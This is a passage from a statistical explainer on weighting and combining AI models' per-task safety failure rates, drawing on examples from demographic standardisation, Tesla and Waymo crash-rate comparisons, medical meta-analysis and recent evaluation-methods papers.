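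The deaths are the same in both columns, but the rate for 1995 nearly doubles because the new standard gives more weight to ages at which more people die. Anderson and Rosenberg warn that a standardised death rate is useful for comparisons but means little by itself, because it doesn't describe a real population. For a safety evaluator, a standardised rate can also be useful by itself. If the weights match the mix of tasks in a real deployment, the rate estimates how often that deployment will fail.

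The cancer death rate rises under one standard and falls under the other because the trend differed by age. Between 1979 and 1995, the rate fell by 33% among people under 25 and by 20% among those aged 25 to 64, but rose by 15% among older people. Deaths from heart disease fell at all ages, so they show a large decline under either standard. The choice of weights matters most when results go in opposite directions for different groups, as they do across tasks for A and B.

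Under age 25, Black Americans' death rate was about twice that of white Americans, but from 65 on it was only 1.1 times as high. The new standard gives more weight to older people, so it lowers the ratio from 1.6 to 1.4. But it raises the difference between the two rates from 289 to 335 deaths per 100,000, because death rates are so much higher in old age. The gap can therefore be truthfully described as narrower or wider. A claim that one model is "40% safer" also reflects only the ratio, so a report should give both failure rates along with the percentage.

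Anderson and Rosenberg say that no single standard population is correct, but that the one chosen should not be abnormal for the groups being compared. By that rule, an evaluator shouldn't weight a coding assistant's results by the mix of requests people make to a general chatbot. Weights also go out of date as use changes. If chat falls from 80% to 60% of what A and B's users do as they hand over more work to agents, the safer choice changes from A to B even though neither model has changed. When evaluators update their weights, they should also recompute older results with the new weights, as the statisticians did back to 1979, so that readers don't mistake a change in the weights for a change in the models.

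### Why indirectly standardised ratios can't be ranked

Direct standardisation needs a failure rate for every task. Sometimes a developer publishes only the total number of failures and the number of runs on each task. *Indirect standardisation* can still compare the model with a reference whose task rates are known. The evaluator works out how many failures the reference would have had on the model's own runs, and divides the model's failures by that number:

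$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{observed failures}}{\text{expected failures}} = \frac{\sum_k n_k r_k}{\sum_k n_k R_k}$$

Here $R_k$ is the reference's failure rate on task $k$. A ratio below 1 means the model failed less often than the reference would have on the same mix.

Comparing two such ratios can mislead when the models ran on different mixes of easy and hard tasks, as models C and D did. Suppose the reference is an older model that fails 5% of easy runs and 10% of hard ones.

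| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Easy runs that failed | 2 of 200 (**1%**) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Hard runs that failed | 80 of 800 (**10%**) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Observed failures | 82 | 46 |
| Expected failures | 90 | 60 |
| Ratio | 0.91 | **0.77** |

C is safer than D, with a lower failure rate on both the easy and the hard tasks. But D improves more on the older model when each is compared on its own runs. D failed 23% less often than the older model would have on D's runs, and C failed 9% less often than the older model would have on C's. D's figure is larger because it depends mostly on easy tasks, where D is much better than the older model, while C's depends mostly on hard tasks, where C only matches the older model.

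Models' ratios are comparable if the models ran on the same mix of tasks, or if each model's failure rate is a constant multiple of the reference rate across tasks. The second condition is hard to check without each model's failure rate on each task, and someone who has those rates can use direct standardisation instead.

### Tesla's Autopilot, 2018 to 2021

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) applies reweighting to a well-known safety claim about Autopilot, a Tesla system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. From 2018, Tesla published the average number of miles between crashes each quarter, both with Autopilot on and for manual driving with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. From July 2018 to March 2021, the crash rate was on average 43% lower with Autopilot on than in manual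 driving with those features.

Drivers mostly used Autopilot on freeways, however, where cars crash less often per mile. Tesla didn't publish crashes by type of road, so Goodall couldn't standardise its figures directly. He filled the gap with data from two other studies:

- Researchers at MIT had recorded 323,384 miles of driving in 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more accounted for 93% of the Autopilot miles, but only 30% of the manual miles. Goodall counted these roads as freeways.
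- A national study had recorded about 3,500 drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. They crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways, and did 28% of their driving on freeways.

In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's published rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If its freeway rate was $f$ and its rate on other roads was $2.01f$, then $0.93f + 0.07 \times 2.01f = 23.9$, so $f$ was 22.3. With the national mix of 28% of miles on freeways and 72% on other roads, its overall rate would have been $0.28f + 0.72 \times 2.01f$, or about 38.6. The mix of roads for manual driving was already close to the national one, so its rate rose only from 48.8 to 49.5.

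| Quarter | Autopilot, published | Manual, published | Autopilot, adjusted | Manual, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2019 | **30.6** | 45.7 | 49.4 | **46.3** |
| Q4 2019 | **32.6** | 47.6 | 52.6 | **48.3** |
| Q1 2020 | **21.4** | 50.3 | **34.5** | 51.0 |
| Q1 2021 | **23.9** | 48.8 | **38.6** | 49.5 |

The adjustment shrank Autopilot's average advantage over all eleven quarters from 43% to 10%. In the second and fourth quarters of 2019, it reversed the order, giving Autopilot the higher crash rate.

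Goodall lists five assumptions behind these numbers. The 2.01 ratio has to hold for Teslas. The MIT mileage, collected by early 2018 and largely around Boston, has to represent Tesla drivers nationally in later years. Roads of the same type have to be equally risky for both kinds of driving, although one group may have met more congestion. Roads with limits of 55 mph or more have to be freeways, though some are not. The national study has to count the same kinds of crashes as Tesla does. To support the mileage figures, Goodall cites a study of Cadillac's similar system, where 99% of use was on freeways.

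Autopilot's estimated advantage depends heavily on the 2.01 ratio. If other roads were about 2.3 times as dangerous as freeways, the average advantage would disappear. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, found ratios from 1.7 to 2.8 for injury crashes in five US urban areas. Under Goodall's method, a ratio of 1.7 gives Autopilot 19% fewer crashes than manual driving, while 2.8 gives it 14% more. Those ratios come from different crashes in different places, so the range is only a rough guide, but it is wide enough that the 10% figure shouldn't be treated as precise. The safer conclusion is that road type explained most of the 43% difference.

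Applying one ratio to both kinds of driving also rules out the pattern seen with A and B. Autopilot could have been better than a human driver on freeways and worse elsewhere, and no one could have detected this from these data.

The numbers are now of historical interest because Tesla revised its past crash rates in January 2023, after finding double-counted crashes and other errors. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) found that the quarterly Autopilot rates had changed by between −10.8% and +12.7%. Tesla had also merged its two categories of manual driving, with and without active safety features, so nobody can repeat the original comparison with the corrected figures.

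### Waymo and Tesla by road type, 2025 and 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its cars with human drivers on similar roads. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the same counties and leaves out freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each county where its cars drive most.

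| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Multiplying each city's benchmark by Waymo's miles there gives about 1,024 expected injury crashes, compared with about 182 for Waymo. The 82% reduction is therefore indirectly standardised, with Waymo's miles as the weights. Any other mix of these five cities would give a reduction between 65% and 90%, the lowest and highest city figures, so the advantage would remain.

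But the percentages can't be used to rank companies or even cities. Waymo's cars crash less often in Phoenix than in San Francisco, yet the reduction compared with human drivers is smaller in Phoenix because human drivers there have far fewer injury crashes. Waymo's reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 82% overall, so a rival that operated only in Phoenix and did as well there as Waymo would report a lower overall figure.

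Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo explain that a benchmark has to match the roads a company drives on, because an average over all roads would make a company that drives on freeways look safer than it is and one that drives on city streets look less safe. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, an earlier Waymo paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), found that region and vehicle type can bias comparisons too. Road type matters more now that Waymo has begun to carry passengers on freeways in California and Arizona, as *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports. A company that compares freeway miles with a benchmark for city streets will overstate its advantage. Waymo's benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day. Waymo notes that crash rates are higher late at night, but the public mileage data are yearly averages.

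Tesla now publishes the counts that Goodall lacked, for a newer system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also needs a human driver to supervise. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, a collection of evidence for European regulators, gives miles and major collisions (those in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed) on four types of road. These are the North American figures for January to October 2025, with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features as the comparison:

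| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual, major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | **0.118** | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | **0.144** | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | **0.383** | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | **0.597** | 0.999 |

Pooling all road types gives FSD a collision rate 61% lower than manual driving. When both rates are weighted by the mix of roads driven manually, FSD's is 48% lower. The difference in road mix therefore accounts for only part of FSD's advantage, and FSD has the lower rate on every type of road.

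Even within each type of road, the miles may not have been equally risky. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the driving, and that drivers may choose to turn FSD on in easier conditions. To explain the whole gap, FSD's highway miles would have to be 45% less risky than the manual ones, and its arterial miles 69% less risky. Better weather and lighter traffic seem unlikely to make that much difference, especially on arterial roads, but the published data can't rule out that differences in driving conditions account for much of the gap.

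In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025), who studies the safety of automated vehicles, made this objection to an earlier Tesla report that divided roads only into highway and non-highway. Koopman called the division "a good start" but found the definition of a highway unclear. FSD probably gets the easier miles, Koopman argued, and the people who pay for it may be safer drivers, so a fair comparison might or might not find it more dangerous than manual driving. The newer dashboard defines its four road types more clearly, but this doesn't show whether FSD gets easier miles.

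Koopman also objected to the comparison group. On highways, Tesla reported 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD and an estimated 1.5 million for the average US vehicle, a ratio of 5.9. But the average US vehicle is over 12 years old. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features travel about 5 million miles per major collision, and using them as the comparison group lowers the ratio to 1.8.

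Government data don't divide these crashes by road type the way Tesla does, so Tesla estimated the US highway average by splitting the national rate according to the pattern in its own manually driven cars. Like Goodall's 2.01 ratio, this works only if the pattern is the same in both groups of drivers.

Crash reports to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, can't replace the companies' figures because manufacturers don't have to say how many miles their cars drove. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators asked the regulator to make manufacturers report mileage and road type, along with the data and methods behind their public safety claims. Outsiders could use that information to do the reweighting themselves.

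In Europe, Tesla reported no collisions in 26.0 million highway miles driven with FSD between April and July 2026, according to EVWire (2026). Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 88 collisions in 266.8 million miles. At that rate, one would expect about nine in 26.0 million miles. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but easier driving conditions might.

### Where a deployment mix can come from

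For a language model, the best source of weights is usually the deployer's logs. A company can draw a random sample of requests, sort them into the test's tasks, and use each task's share as its weight. The sample has to be large enough to support a choice between the models. If 70% of requests are chat, a sample of 400 gives a 95% interval of about 65% to 75%, which includes the two-thirds break-even point. It takes about 730 requests to show that the share is above two-thirds.

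A company that hasn't deployed a model yet can start from published usage studies, such as those in which OpenAI and Anthropic sorted large samples of conversations by subject or type of work. These studies cover the users of particular products, who may differ greatly from the company's own employees or customers. The studies' categories also rarely match those of a safety test. A category such as "writing" or "education" doesn't show how many requests touch on self-harm, for example, so someone has to read or classify a sample again.

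Each task type's share of use must be measured in the same unit as the failure rates. Suppose a study reports that 60% of messages are for chat, 30% for coding and 10% for browser tasks. If each chat request takes one message and each coding or browser request takes five, then chat makes up 60 of every 68 requests, or 88%. B looks safer when the failure rates are weighted by messages, but A looks safer when they are weighted by requests, the unit the test counted.

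The mix of tasks in the logs also depends on which model people were using. Users give more browser jobs to a model that does them well and stop asking for things it refuses, just as drivers choose when to turn on Autopilot. Replacing the model can therefore change the mix. An evaluator should check the mix again after release, but still use the same mix for both models in any comparison.

Testers can instead draw test items from real requests, as OpenAI does in some of its tests of factual errors, so the pooled rate needs no reweighting. But private conversations are hard to share with outside evaluators, and rare, dangerous requests may hardly appear in the sample.

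### When the mix is unknown

Even someone without usage data can often set limits. A company might be confident that chat will make up between 70% and 90% of requests and browser jobs no more than 10%. The difference between two standardised rates changes in a straight line as the weights change, so its largest and smallest values are always at the corners of the range:

| Chat | Coding | Browser | Model A's rate minus B's (points) |
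|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0% | −0.9 |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | −0.1 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | −2.3 |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | −1.5 |

Model A has the lower failure rate at all four corners, and so everywhere in the range. At one corner its lead is only 0.1 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. If browser jobs could reach 15%, Model B would lead by 0.3 points at 70% chat, and the company would need a better estimate of its mix before choosing.

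If nobody can set useful limits on the mix of tasks in use, the evaluator should publish each model's failure rate on each task, along with the break-even points, and name an overall winner only if one model is better on every task.

Some requests may not belong to any task in the test. Suppose 10% of a company's requests involve editing images, which the tester never tried, and the other 90% have the same mix of tasks as the test. A's overall failure rate could then be anywhere from 3.0%, if it never fails at image editing, to 13.0%, if it always does. Rescaling the other weights to add up to 100% would give 3.3%, which assumes that A fails as often at image editing as at the other tasks.

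### What reweighting cannot fix

Reweighting by task doesn't correct for differences between the test and actual use within a task. Suppose 80 of the 800 chat items are medical questions, and all eight of A's chat failures are on those. A fails 10% of medical questions and no other chat requests. If medical questions make up 30% of chat in actual use, A's chat failure rate will be 3%, not 1%. With 80% chat, 15% coding and 5% browser jobs, A's overall rate rises from 3.3% to 4.9%. If B's chat failures are spread evenly over all subjects, its overall rate stays at 4.5%, and B is safer even though the mix of tasks hasn't changed.

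The remedy is to split chat into medical and other questions and weight them separately. This requires enough test items in each part and usage data split the same way, and some finer differences will always remain unmeasured. For example, Tesla's four types of road are better than two, but they still combine driving on sunny afternoons with driving on icy nights.

Unlike ordinary users, attackers choose the task on which a model is weakest, so logs from an old model show only where attackers found weaknesses in that model.

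Attacks aimed at one type of task may barely change the standardised rate. Suppose that attackers make 2% of all requests and send only browser jobs, while everyone else keeps the 80/15/5 mix. A's overall failure rate rises from 3.3% to 3.6%, and B's from 4.5% to 4.6%. A still looks safer, although attackers succeed 20% of the time with A and only 8% with B. A claim about misuse therefore still needs each model's highest failure rate on any single task.

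## Combining tasks by meta-analysis

Reweighting gives a failure rate for a known mix of tasks, but it doesn't show whether the gap between two models is similar from task to task, or what it might be on untested tasks. Medical researchers face the same two problems when several trials have tested the same drug. They use *meta-analysis*, the statistical combination of results from separate studies, and an evaluator can do the same by treating tasks as trials and runs as patients.

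### Why reviewers don't add up patients

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns in its handbook against combining trials by adding up all the patients who took the drug, adding up all those who didn't, and comparing the two totals. This method is the medical version of the pooled rate. Treating the patients as if they had all been in a single "mega" trial can bias the comparison and make the result look more precise than it is.

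The bias arises because a comparison is fair only between groups in the same trial. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated patients in one trial alike on average, but the patients in another trial may be much sicker, or their doctors may follow them for longer. If the trials with low-risk patients gave the drug to a larger share of their patients, the drug will look safer in the totals than it is. Adding up the trials does no harm if the underlying risk is the same in all of them, but *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches* notes that this is rarely so. Cochrane's *Introduction to meta-analysis*, a set of training slides, slightly overstates the problem when it says that adding up "breaks randomisation, will give the wrong answer".

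The best-known case is rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. In 2007 Nissen and Wolski published a meta-analysis of 42 trials and reported that the drug raised the risk of a heart attack. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, added up the same patients:

| | Patients | Heart attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosiglitazone | 15,556 | 86 | **0.55%** |
| Control | 12,277 | 72 | 0.59% |

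The totals across trials favour rosiglitazone, with an odds ratio of 0.94 (95% interval 0.69 to 1.29). Nissen and Wolski compared patients only within each trial and then combined the comparisons, which gave an odds ratio of 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98).

The reversal came from unequal group sizes. In many trials the rosiglitazone group was much larger than the control group, partly because Nissen and Wolski had merged several rosiglitazone groups into one. Many of these trials were also short, so hardly anyone in them had a heart attack. These trials added thousands of low-risk patients to the rosiglitazone total, while one large trial added many heart attacks to the control total. Rücker and Schumacher found no statistical sign that the drug's effect differed between trials. The reversal was therefore caused by an unequal mix, as it was for models C and D, and not by different strengths like those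 that separate A and B.

Such reversals are uncommon in medicine. Rücker and Schumacher checked 157 other meta-analyses and found that simple pooling changed the direction of the result in nine, though all nine effects were too small to distinguish from chance. A more serious case is a 1999 analysis of circumcision and HIV. According to *Does Male Circumcision Protect against Sexually Transmitted Infections?*, simple pooling produced Simpson's paradox in that analysis, and later meta-analyses that avoided the mistake found a strong protective effect.

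The rosiglitazone case is good evidence against adding up trials but much weaker evidence against the drug. It is still unclear whether rosiglitazone causes heart attacks. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) showed in *Rosiglitazone* that the result could be significant or not, depending on which reasonable method was used. When they kept only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference between the groups, the evidence of harm grew stronger (p = 0.01). When they measured the difference in risk instead of the odds ratio and added 12 trials in which nobody had a heart attack, it weakened (p = 0.06). The drug got a boxed warning in 2007, but a later trial of 4,447 patients had too few heart attacks to settle the question (hazard ratio 1.14, 0.80 to 1.63), according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. *Rosiglitazone use and associated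 adverse event rates in Canada* reports that an independent review of that trial's data confirmed its findings.

### Compare within tasks, then combine

Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook, describe meta-analysis as a process with two stages. The reviewer first measures the effect within each study, then takes a weighted average of the effects. For two AI models, the first stage gives a difference $d_k$ on each task, which is A's failure rate minus B's. The second stage gives

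$$\text{combined difference} = \frac{\sum_k w_k d_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Each task now has the same weight for both models, so an unequal mix of tasks can't reverse the result. C comes out safer than D whatever the weights are.

A and B ran the same items, so even their pooled difference of −1.2 points respects this rule. (Medical reviewers often call the result of the second stage a "pooled estimate", which is not the same thing as a pooled rate.)

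The weights are still open. An evaluator could choose them to fit the claim, but meta-analysts usually base them on precision. Let $v_k$ be the sampling variance of $d_k$, the square of its standard error. If the two models' results are independent, and each made $n_k$ runs on the task, then

$$v_k = \frac{r^A_k(1-r^A_k) + r^B_k(1-r^B_k)}{n_k}$$

*Common-effect* weights, $1/v_k$, are based on the assumption that the true difference between the models is the same on every task, so the observed differences vary only by chance. If that is true, these weights give the most precise estimate possible.

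*Random-effects* weights are $1/(v_k + \tau^2)$. Here the true difference varies from task to task around a mean, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true differences. With either kind of weight, the standard error of the combined difference is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the weights.

Common-effect and random-effects weights are identical when $\tau^2$ is zero. Common-effect weights are roughly proportional to task size, as in the pooled rate, when failure rates are similar across tasks, because $v_k$ shrinks in proportion to the number of runs. As $\tau^2$ grows, the differences in $v_k$ matter less and the random-effects weights approach equality, as in the task-averaged rate. Equal weights make sense when every task has its own true difference, because another 10,000 chat requests would then give the evaluator a lot of information about chat but none about browser jobs.

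### A and B on the scale

A's failure rate minus B's is −3 points on chat, +4 on coding and +12 on browser jobs. If we treat the two models' results as independent samples, the standard errors of these differences are 0.78, 3.12 and 6.84 points. The common-effect estimate is then −2.4 points, with a 95% interval from −3.9 to −0.9, so A looks clearly safer.

But that estimate assumes a single true difference, and the data fit the assumption badly. The usual check is a statistic called $Q$, which adds up the squared distances of the task results from the combined estimate $\hat d$, each divided by its sampling variance:

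$$Q = \sum_k \frac{(d_k - \hat d)^2}{v_k}$$

Chat contributes 0.6 to $Q$, coding 4.2 and browser jobs 4.4, for a total of 9.2. If the tasks' results differed only by chance, $Q$ would average 2, one less than the number of tasks, and would reach 9.2 about 1% of the time.

The excess over 2 gives an estimate of $\tau^2$. In the simplest method, named after DerSimonian and Laird, it is

$$\tau^2 = \frac{Q - (K-1)}{\sum w_k - \sum w_k^2 / \sum w_k}$$

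with $w_k = 1/v_k$. For A and B this is 7.23 / 0.233, or about 31. The square root, 5.6 points, is the standard deviation of the true differences between tasks. (Reviewers often express this variation as I², the share of the variance that isn't due to chance, or as a prediction interval, a range expected to hold the result for a new task.)

With $\tau^2$ at 31, the random-effects estimate is +2.3 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +9.7. B is now slightly ahead, but the comparison is undecided. The whole scale looks like this:

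| $\tau^2$ | Chat weight | Coding weight | Browser weight | A − B (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (common-effect) | 93.0% | 5.8% | 1.2% | −2.4 | −3.9 to −0.9 |
| 2 | 78.4% | 17.4% | 4.2% | −1.2 | −4.0 to +1.6 |
| 5.5 | 65.9% | 26.4% | 7.7% | 0.0 | −3.9 to +3.9 |
| 31 (estimated) | 45.8% | 35.5% | 18.6% | +2.3 | −5.2 to +9.7 |
| 100 | 38.4% | 35.2% | 26.4% | +3.4 | −8.8 to +15.6 |
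| Very large | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | +4.3 | Unlimited |

The task-averaged difference of +4.3 is at the bottom. The pooled difference is just below the top, and its weights of 80%, 15% and 5% are close to those in the second row. Common-effect weights give chat more than its 80% share of the items because both models rarely fail on chat, and a failure rate near zero has a small sampling variance.

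Another method, Mantel–Haenszel, weights the difference in rates on task $k$ by $n^A_k n^B_k/(n^A_k + n^B_k)$, where $n^A_k$ and $n^B_k$ are the two models' run counts on that task. When the models have equal counts on every task, the weights are proportional to task size, so the method gives exactly the pooled difference. C and D have unequal counts, and their weights are 160 for each task, which puts C ahead by 3 points.

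Three tasks are too few to show how far down the scale A and B belong. A 95% interval for $\tau^2$ by the Q-profile method runs from 1.7 to about 2,200, which includes 5.5, the value at which the order of the models changes. Using a better estimator doesn't help much. Restricted maximum likelihood, the default in Cochrane's software, gives 33, and the Paule-Mandel method gives 35.

The random-effects interval is also too narrow, because it treats the estimate of 31 as exact. The Hartung–Knapp method, a common correction, widens it to −14.8 to +19.3. Deeks and colleagues think that with three studies the ordinary interval is probably too narrow and the corrected one probably too wide, and they advise reviewers to compare the two. Neither interval shows which model is safer here. Deeks and colleagues also advise against using a test such as $Q$ to choose between common-effect and random-effects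 weights, because it can easily miss real variation when there are few studies.

### Rare failures and ratios

Failures can be very rare in safety tests, a problem most capability tests don't have. If neither model fails any of 50 items on a task, the formula gives a sampling variance of zero, and the task gets infinite weight. Software usually avoids such zeros by adding half a failure to each count, which introduces other distortions. Deeks and colleagues advise against inverse-variance weights such as $1/v_k$, whether common-effect or random-effects, when events are rare. Mantel–Haenszel weights for a difference in failure rates avoid the problem because they depend only on the number of runs.

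A milder form of this problem occurs even when the observed failure rates are well above zero. If both models happen to fail less often on a task than their true failure rates predict, the task's estimated variance is also smaller, so it gets more weight than it would if they had happened to fail more often.

The evaluator also has to choose between differences and ratios. Deeks and colleagues recommend combining ratios in most cases, because a drug's relative effect tends to be more consistent across trials than its absolute effect. A fails 0.25 times as often as B on chat, 1.67 times as often on coding and 2.5 times as often on browser jobs. The combined ratio, using common-effect weights, is 0.83, with an interval from 0.51 to 1.36, so A no longer has a clear lead.

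It disappears because the precision of a ratio depends mostly on the number of failures, not the number of runs. The chat items produced 40 failures between the two models, coding 24 and browser jobs 14, so their weights are 41%, 38% and 20%. With random-effects weights, the ratio is 0.98, almost a tie, with an interval from 0.23 to 4.1. The finding that A is "clearly safer" therefore depended on assuming a single true difference across tasks and on measuring it in a particular way.

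For deployment decisions, differences in failure rates are usually a better choice than ratios, because they can be used to calculate how many failures a model would avoid. Halving a failure rate of 0.02% prevents far fewer failures than halving a rate of 20% over the same number of uses.

### Should precision decide the weights?

Common-effect weighting gives browser jobs only 1.2% of the total weight because the tester wrote only 50 of them. Random-effects weighting raises this to 18.6%, but that figure also depends on the item counts. If browser jobs are 5% of use, or if they are the only task in which a model can do serious damage, neither weight reflects the risk.

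In medicine, weighting trials by precision is harmless when every trial estimates the same effect, because the weights then affect only the precision of the answer. When the effects differ, the weights also change what the average means. Deeks and colleagues warn that a common-effect estimate may then describe an effect that exists in no actual population.

Another weakness of the random-effects model is that it treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger set, which they aren't. Testers pick tasks because they are easy to score, because an earlier model failed on them, or because a colleague had already written the software. It's also hard to say what larger set chat, coding and browser tasks would be a sample of.

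Meta-analysts can reply that trials aren't a random sample either. Deeks and colleagues describe the random-effects model as a way to represent ignorance. The reviewer doesn't know why the effects differ, so he or she treats the differences as if they were random. This is reasonable when the evaluator can't predict which tasks will favour which AI model. It is less reasonable if everyone expected A to be weak on agent work, because coding and browser jobs are then not interchangeable with chat.

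This reply justifies $\tau^2$ better than it justifies the weights. The spread between tasks can fairly serve as a warning about untested tasks, but that doesn't justify giving chat 45.8% of the weight in a claim about risk. An evaluator can compute the differences within tasks, as meta-analysts do, and then apply weights that suit the claim, such as the deployment mix used in a standardised rate. The formula for the standard error is the same as for a standardised rate, with $v_k$ in place of the sampling variance of one model's rate.

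With weights of 80%, 15% and 5%, A's average failure rate is 1.2 points lower than B's, and the interval for A minus B is −2.9 to +0.5. With equal weights, A's rate is 4.3 points higher, with an interval of −0.6 to +9.3. Both intervals include zero, so 1,000 items are not quite enough to establish either difference once we account for uncertainty in the two models' rates.

Those intervals are wider than they need to be, because A and B ran the same items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends *paired analysis*, which computes the standard error from the difference between the models' scores on each item. If both models tend to fail the same items, taking the difference cancels out the items' difficulty. In Miller's example, where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance by a third without requiring more data.

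The counts for A and B don't show which items each model failed, but they limit how much the failures can overlap. Suppose the overlap is as large as possible, so that on each task the model with fewer failures fails only items that the other also fails. The interval for the pooled difference then runs from −2.3 to just below zero, and the interval for the task-averaged difference runs from +1.1 to +7.5. In this best case, the same data would establish that A is safer on one average and that B is safer on the other. More precision makes this disagreement clearer but doesn't resolve it, because the two averages weight the tasks differently.

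Pairing barely reduces the uncertainty about untested tasks. Even with the greatest possible overlap, the random-effects interval would narrow only from 7.5 to about 7 points either side of the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only three tasks, so the way to reduce it is to add tasks rather than items.

### Clustered errors

Many AI evaluations leave out error bars, and those that include them often treat every item as independent, even though items come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which account for this grouping. In results from Anthropic models, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, 1.88 times on a set of maths problems translated into many languages, and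 1.10 times on another reading test.

Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% below their correct size. *evalci* (2026), which presents a free program for paired and clustered comparisons, attributes the problem to a lack of convenient tools rather than of statistical theory.

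For a comparison of two models, the clustered formula uses the differences. If the clusters are whole tasks and $\bar d$ is the pooled difference, Miller's formula becomes

$$\text{clustered standard error} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_k n_k^2\,(d_k - \bar d)^2}$$

For A and B, the clustered standard error is 1.77 points, about twice the unclustered error of 0.85. The pooled difference is still −1.2, but its interval is now −4.7 to +2.3. Clustering widens the interval to allow for a different draw of tasks, without changing the estimate or its weights. It suits an evaluator who wants to keep a pooled rate and report its precision honestly. But it is reliable only with many clusters, such as DROP's 588 passages. Three tasks are far too few, so the 1.77 is only an illustration.

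*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that clustered errors and $\tau^2$ account for the same correlation between items under a simple model, in which every cluster shifts the scores by a random amount with variance $\tau^2$. When scores are much more uniform within some clusters than others, a single $\tau^2$ is only an approximation, but Miller's formula still estimates the right variance.

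That simple model gives every AI model the same random shift on a task, so the shift cancels when one AI model's score is subtracted from another's. Its $\tau^2$ measures how much tasks vary in difficulty, whereas the 31 for A and B measures how much the gap between them varies. An evaluator who fits such a model to A and B has to add a separate term for each AI model on each task. Without those terms, the analysis assumes that the gap is the same on every task, which rules out the pattern that causes the reversal.

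### NIST's two accuracies

An error bar also depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test, from *generalised accuracy*, which is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the test could have included.

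The same distinction applies to failure rates. In the earlier example of 100 items with 100 runs each, the standard error was about 0.2 percentage points for the failure rate on those items and about 1.5 percentage points for the rate on similar requests.

Keller and colleagues tested their methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks, which cover graduate-level science, difficult reasoning and exam questions in many languages. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. So when two models have close failure rates, there can be good evidence that one did better on this test but not that it does better on similar requests. The common shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy,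 but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy.

The method they propose is a *generalised linear mixed model*. In its basic form, the model predicts the log-odds of success from how able the AI model is and how hard the question is, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve:

$$\log\frac{p_{im}}{1-p_{im}} = a_m + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $p_{im}$ is the chance that AI model $m$ gets question $i$ right. In NIST's results, the method gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from plain averages, with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, and the method includes some ways to check them.

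A mixed model can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On the task about data in tables, their results tended to be consistent on each question but varied a lot between questions. On the task about logical fallacies, the results varied less between questions and were less consistent on each one. In a safety test, the second pattern would mean a higher any-of-k rate for the same average.

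None of this decides between A and B, because generalised accuracy only covers new questions of the kinds already in the test. A claim about new kinds of task needs another level in the statistical model.

### HiBayES and partial pooling

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides those levels. It is a statistical framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for data with runs inside items, items inside tasks and tasks inside broader domains. The framework is *Bayesian*, which means the evaluator states in advance how plausible different values are (the prior) and updates this with the data. The result is a probability for each possible value instead of a single estimate.

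The main idea is *partial pooling*. An evaluator could estimate the gap between A and B on each task separately, which gives noisy results on small tasks, or assume the same gap everywhere, which is wrong if the tasks differ. Partial pooling moves each task's estimate part of the way towards the overall mean $\hat\mu$:

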